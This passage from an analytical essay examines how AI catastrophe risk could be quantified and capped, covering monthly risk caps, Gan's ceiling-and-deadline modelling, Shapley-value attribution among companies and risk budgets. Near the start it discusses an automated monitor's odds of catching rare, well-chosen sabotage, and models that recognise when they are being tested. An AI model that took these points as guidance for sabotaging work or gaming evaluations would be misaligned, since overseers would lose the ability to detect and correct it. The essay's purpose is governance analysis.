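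The threshold depends on the assumption that there are ten groups. If AI's reputation attracts fifty groups instead, a model that doubles their chances of success adds 0.005 successes a year, five times the accepted amount, and still passes the test. If a company publishes only the capability threshold, outsiders cannot tell when it has gone out of date.

Anthropic says it relies on argument because it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. It concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment. This variation is also the main case for numerical estimates, which let outsiders compare companies, add up risks and spot contradictions. An assessor who has to write down a percentage also soon has to ask what period it covers.

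Some of the inputs for a numerical estimate already exist. In February, Anthropic's automatic monitor checked at least 10% of prompts from most employees who used its coding tool. If the monitor recognised every act of sabotage it checked, it would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 acts, but only a 10% chance of catching a single act. If it recognised half of them, the chances would be 64% and 5%. These calculations assume that detections are independent, which is doubtful if a model hides its actions the same way each time. Even so, they show more clearly than the phrase "moderate mitigating factor" why rare, well-chosen sabotage is harder to guard against than frequent sabotage.

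One objection to publishing a number is that an unreliable number can do more harm than a vague word. People would repeat a published 0.1% without its assumptions, as they did with Compton's three in a million, and a company under commercial pressure could adjust a few inputs until the result was acceptable. Both dangers are real, but a company can adjust a verbal rating just as easily, and nobody outside can check how it was reached. Publishing a range would be more honest than publishing either a single number or a verbal rating. "Between 0.01% and 1% over the next six months" spans a factor of a hundred, but it still excludes 5%, which "low" does not.

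The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a more fundamental objection, that the existing frameworks imply a confidence nobody can justify. A promise to add safeguards at a threshold assumes that the developer will recognise the threshold in time and that adequate safeguards will exist. MIRI researchers Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one.

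The objection is strongest for models that can recognise when they are being tested, which is the weakness METR found in the assessment of Opus 4.6. It is weaker for a model that fails at long tasks even when it has every reason to succeed. It applies equally to numbers and words, since a precise 0.1% can imply more confidence than "low". But a company can use a number to show its lack of confidence. If it couldn't defend any figure below 5% for the next six months, it could publish that figure, and officials would then know they were being asked to accept it.

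## Caps and budgets for AI risk

Once a company has estimated its risk over a stated period, a government can set a limit on that estimate. A risk cap limits the estimated risk in each period, such as a month. A risk budget sets a total to be divided among companies, training runs or months. Both are still proposals for AI catastrophe.

### The 1% monthly cap

In August 2026, AI Futures Project described four ways to slow frontier AI, the most demanding of which is its proposed cap. The three simpler ones are a temporary pause, a requirement to reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, and a rule that companies may automate AI research only with older models. The group thinks a well-run cap would be best because companies could choose how to become safer. For example, they could switch to an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but less dangerous.

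The 1% comes from the group's worked example. In that example, the chance of takeover is 75% if companies go at full speed and take 18 months to develop AI that outperforms top experts, and around 40% under regulation that keeps the United States ahead of China. The group says that, with three companies, this means roughly 1% per company per month.

The group doesn't show its arithmetic, but a reader can reconstruct it. A 40% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.17 per company if the three companies' risks are equal and independent. The monthly figure depends on how long the climb takes.

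| Length of the climb | Monthly risk per company that adds up to 40% | Total risk if each company runs at 1% every month |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.95% | 42% |
| 30 months | 0.57% | 60% |

The published 1% matches the first row. But the climb takes 18 months only without regulation, and the cap is meant to slow it down. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so a regulated climb could last up to 30 months. A 1% cap would then allow a total risk of 60%, well above the intended 40%.

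The 1% is also an average. The early months are probably safer than the later ones, so the group would set the monthly maximum higher. If companies reached a 2% maximum every month, the total risk over 18 months would be 66%. The 40% therefore depends on their staying far below the maximum early on.

The 40% cap is the group's guess at what the United States could achieve alone, not a level of risk the group considers acceptable. The group would tighten the cap if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. The cap would therefore be loosest during an all-out race, when the danger is likely to be greatest.

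The group offers the numbers only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of the climb and how hard it is to make AI safe. It also expects companies to press assessors for low estimates. A hostile government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove the bias, whereas cheating on a compute quota is easier to detect. A limit on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to pay for safety research that would take years to help. For these reasons the group would start with the simpler rules.

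### A ceiling joined to a deadline

A cap can slow development so much that a rival gets ahead. Gan therefore asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months compared with full-speed development.

The study's starting numbers, including the one-year lead, come from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, that companies obey the rules, and that safety knowledge gained on early models fully protects later ones. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the industry, or about 1.6% per company.

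Whether the two promises are compatible depends on how much safety research reduces later hazard. Gan infers the size of this reduction by assuming that the 40% outcome results from a 12-month pause at the start of the climb. Under that assumption, each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would alone carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If a company devoted all its compute to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan infers, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months before the deadline. Keeping both promises would therefore be impossible if safety research were less than 57% as productive as that.

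That minimum is too generous, because a company that devotes everything to safety never develops the final model. In Gan's workable plan, the company spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can keep to that path with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. The company keeps both promises under this plan if productivity is at least 69% of the inferred value. Between 57% and 69%, the study does not establish whether any plan would work.

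At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, against 75% at full speed. These two figures assume different levels of research productivity. The 75% assumes the full inferred value, at which the plan would leave only a 2% risk. If research were half as productive and nothing else changed, the full-speed risk would be 93.5%. The plan's advantage in Gan's scenario is therefore larger than the difference between 8% and 75%.

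The ceiling itself accounts for little of the reduction in risk. An industry that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than with no rule. A company could also comply by developing at full speed until it reached the ceiling, then slowing just enough to stay there and moving the freed compute into safety. At the full inferred productivity, that leaves a risk of 64.5%, because the hazard reaches the ceiling after about 13 months and stays high for the rest of development. Under the same ceiling and deadline, the risk can therefore be 2% or 64.5%, depending on when the company does its safety research.

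A ceiling can increase the total risk if safety research is weak. If that research is a quarter as productive as inferred, companies that slow down only when they reach the ceiling would need 52 extra months, and the risk would rise from 75% to 95%. Here Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75% by assuming that the models are less dangerous to begin with. When Gan instead keeps the models' danger the same and halves the productivity, the ceiling lowers the risk from 93.5% to 88.1%, but companies miss the deadline by almost 21 months.

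The workable plan would also give customers nothing for 30 months, which Gan counts as a loss of 13% of the value of five years of services. A company that depends on revenue might not survive that long. At the full inferred productivity, a version with 7.5 months of preparation would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, but about half of the value over two years. It would also leave an 8% risk.

Gan stresses that all of these inputs are judgments. The assumption about how much early safety knowledge stays useful matters especially. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end of the climb, the plan would need 107% of the inferred productivity instead of 69%, and would fail even if the inference were exactly right. The study is good evidence that a monthly ceiling needs an accompanying rule about safety research, but almost no evidence that 8% is achievable.

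### What each unit rewards

A company will look for the cheapest way to meet a cap, which sometimes leaves the total risk unchanged or increases it. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe if every company runs an independent risk of exactly 1% a month, which complies with the cap.

| Companies | 18 months | 30 months | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 26% | 45% |
| 3 | 42% | 60% | 84% |
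| 6 | 66% | 84% | 97% |

A monthly cap on risk doesn't limit the number of months, and it can forbid the safer of two plans. Suppose a company could complete a dangerous step in one month at a risk of 3%, or spread it over six months at 0.9% each. Only the slower plan meets a 1% monthly cap, but its total risk is 5.3%. Under a yearly cap, a company could take the whole year's permitted risk in one week. Limiting both the total risk and the risk in the worst single period, as Rootzén and Katz proposed for dikes, would address both problems.

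A cap on the risk of each training run gives companies an incentive to split their runs, as in the earlier example of a climb in 69 runs. A regulator would do better to cap the total risk of a specified advance in capability, however many runs it takes.

Under a cap per company, the total permitted risk grows whenever a new company enters. An existing company could also divide its work between two subsidiaries and claim 1% for each. Two companies that merged would lose one of their allowances, even if the merger ended a dangerous race between them.

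Adding a company need not add a full share of danger, because it may only take business from the others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models both possibilities. If the industry's hazard at a given research effort does not depend on the number of companies, the risk still rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four, because more rivals make each company race harder. If every company brings its own hazard, companies may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one company to five.

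National caps have a similar gap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a monthly ceiling that lowers the leading country's own risk but raises the world's if a rival country keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader mainly late in development, which lets the rival catch up when models are most dangerous. Minimum compute shares for customers and safety spread the delay more evenly and don't have this effect in the model. However, the AI Futures Project counts late slowing as an advantage of its cap, because an extra month of safety work is worth more when capable models can help with it. Which effect matters more depends mainly on whether the rival slows down too.

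### Dividing one catastrophe among companies

A cap per company also requires a way to decide how much of the risk to attribute to each one. This is difficult when several companies could cause the same catastrophe.

Suppose companies A and B trained their models on the same flawed data. The flaw creates a 0.4% yearly risk of catastrophe, whether one of them deploys its model or both do. Company C has an unrelated 0.1% yearly risk. The total yearly risk is 0.5%, ignoring the tiny chance of two catastrophes in one year.

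| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if the company operated alone | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Fall in total risk if the company closed | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Shapley value | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The first method counts the shared flaw twice. The second assigns no risk to either A or B, because removing either one alone would leave the catastrophe just as likely.

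The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids both errors. To calculate it, an analyst imagines the companies entering the industry one at a time, notes how much risk each adds on arrival, and averages each company's additions over every possible order. Company A adds 0.4% in the half of the orders where it arrives before B and nothing in the other half, so its share is 0.2%.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) gives a reason to prefer the Shapley value, which is the only method that meets the paper's three conditions for dividing blame. The shares should add up to the group's total, members who contribute equally should get equal shares, and a member who contributes more in one situation than in another should not get a smaller share in the first. *Multivariate Markov-Switching models and tail risk interdependence* (2013) uses the Shapley value to divide a financial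 system's total risk among its institutions, and notes that the resulting ranking can differ from one based on a standard measure of each institution's risk.

The method also works when a catastrophe requires two companies, for example if one company's model finds a weakness in a power grid and another's exploits it. Neither company would create this risk alone, and closing either would eliminate it, so the Shapley value assigns half the risk to each.

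With many companies, the number of possible orders is enormous. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) describes a shortcut for losses that spread through a network. The shortcut gives more weight to those who could have stopped the loss on many of its paths, especially short ones, and none to those who only suffer it. The results equal the Shapley values of a related game. For AI, the harder task would be to estimate the risk for every combination of companies.

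The Shapley value is a poor basis for a cap because a company's share can fall while its model stays just as dangerous. When B copies A's training data, A's share falls from 0.4% to 0.2%. If ten companies' models had the same flaw, each company's share would be only 0.04%. A regulator would do better to cap the risk each company would pose operating alone, limit the industry's total risk to cover dangerous combinations, and use Shapley values only to divide costs such as insurance premiums.

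Attribution matters because companies now bear only part of the harm they risk. In Gan's racing model, a catastrophe destroys the value of all three companies, but each considers only its own loss when deciding how fast to go. If each company fully counted the hazard its own research adds, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%. It would fall to 12% if arriving early no longer helped a company win the market, and to 6% if all three followed a common rule that maximised their joint value. These figures depend on the same judgments as the ceiling study, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The results still suggest that making companies accountable for their own risk would leave much of the problem unsolved.

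Gan applies the same model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each company would still gain as much by going faster. Even if every company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only to 54%, partly because the companies would respond by racing harder.

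A company can pay for its share of a catastrophe afterwards only if courts and creditors survive. For an irreversible AI takeover, regulators would have to attribute the risk to companies in advance and either charge them for it or limit it.

### Risk budgets

Unlike a cap, a risk budget shrinks as a company uses it. The AI Futures Project's 40% could be expressed as a budget of 0.51 in cumulative hazard for the whole climb, or 0.17 per company. A company that used 0.05 in its first year would have 0.12 left for the rest of the climb, however long that took. Gan mentions such a budget and notes that it would limit the probability of catastrophe directly, whereas a monthly ceiling would not.

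Such a budget would be hard to enforce once a company had used it up, because the models already in use would keep adding risk even if the company stopped all training. If they added 0.3% a month, a company with 0.5% left would have to switch them off in less than two months. It would therefore need to keep part of its budget in reserve for them.

Companies would also ask for renewals. A company that got through two years safely could argue, correctly as a forecast, that the risk it took is over. But a regulator who renewed the budget every two years would in effect be running a two-year cap with no limit on the number of periods.

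Other proposals divide the risk within a single company or system. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to be divided among different capabilities. A developer focused on coding, for example, could allow more risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks and less from everything else. Experts would then translate each share into a test score and a required safeguard. In a fictional example, a score of 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, triggers a given level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

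Dividing a developer's total risk budget among kinds of danger links the total to tests the company can run, but the parts can be added only if they share a severity threshold. Adding a 1% chance of losing $500 million to a 1% chance of a pandemic does not give a meaningful total. If five kinds of danger with the same threshold were each allotted 1% a year, the developer's total would be about 5% a year.

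Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, apply the idea to one deployed system and divide its risk budget among its data, hardware and model. They measure risk as expected harm over a stated period, so harms of different sizes can share one scale. Each component must stay within its own limit. If the limits were 4, 3 and 3, a system with risks of 5, 1 and 1 would exceed the first limit, even though its total of 7 is below the combined limit of 10.

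Banerjee and Raju's software would continually estimate these risks from the system's visible behaviour and intervene when one rose too high. Risk the system has already taken doesn't reduce how much it may take later, so the limits work more like caps than budgets. Their guarantees require accurate estimates of how likely the system is to exceed its limits, which would be very hard to check for a catastrophe that has never happened.

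| Proposal | Whose risk | How the limit divides | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Each company | Equally among three companies | Each month |
| Gan's cumulative budget | The whole industry | Among the months of the climb | The whole climb |
| *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | One developer | Among capabilities | A year, in its example |
| Banerjee and Raju | One deployed system | Among data, hardware and model | A stated period, with limits at every moment |

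The last two proposals would let the world's total risk grow with every new developer or system. The AI Futures Project's cap would too, because the group divides its 40% among three companies and a fourth would add its own 1%. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to measure risk in a way that allows comparison between companies and shows how it accumulates across the industry. A complete scheme would start from an industry total and reduce every company's share when another entered, which the existing companies would have strong reasons to oppose.

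### One developer in several units

In an invented example, a developer completes two training runs a year, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe. All its deployed models together add 0.02% a month. For simplicity, each run's entire risk falls in one month.

| Unit | Risk | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 0.2% | Given |
| Month without a run | 0.02% | Given |
| Month with a run | 0.22% | 1 − 0.998 × 0.9998 |
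| Average month | 0.053% | 1 − (1 − 0.0064)^(1/12) |
| Year | 0.64% | 1 − 0.998² × 0.9998¹² |
| Decade | 6.2% | 1 − (1 − 0.0064)^10 |

The largest figure is about 300 times the smallest, although they all describe the same developer. The per-run figure leaves out deployment, which accounts for more than a third of the yearly risk. No actual month carries the average monthly risk. The developer would easily meet a cap of 1% a month but would exceed one of 0.5% a year.

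The decade figure is the least reliable, because it assumes that models stay equally dangerous for ten years. If the hazard doubled every two years, the ten-year risk would be about 33%. If the assessors were unsure of the yearly rate, the ten-year risk would be lower than 6.2%. For example, a 10% chance that the developer's methods carry a 6.4% yearly risk, and a 90% chance that they carry none, also gives 0.64% for the first year but only 4.8% for the decade.

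If the risks from three such developers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1.9%. If all their risk comes from one shared cause, the chance is 0.64%, the same as for one developer. If half of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause, it is about 1.3%.

A full risk statement for this developer, with invented details for the parts that the numbers leave open, could read:

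> There is a 0.64% chance that this developer's activities in 2027 will cause a catastrophe by the end of 2032. A catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI or an event that kills more than a million people. The figure combines 0.2% for each of two training runs with 0.02% a month for all models in use, inside and outside the company. The highest risk in any month is 0.22%. These figures include risk from the theft of model weights. They assume that current safeguards stay in force and that neither run produces a model able to replace the company's researchers. The risk is absolute, so it includes catastrophes that another company's models would have caused anyway. It is the mean of five outside assessors' estimates, which range from 0.1% to 2%. The combined risk from this developer and two similar ones is between 0.64%, if their risks share a single cause, and 1.9%, if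 they are independent. If this developer's annual risk stayed constant for ten years, its total risk would be 6.2%, but the assessors do not expect that.
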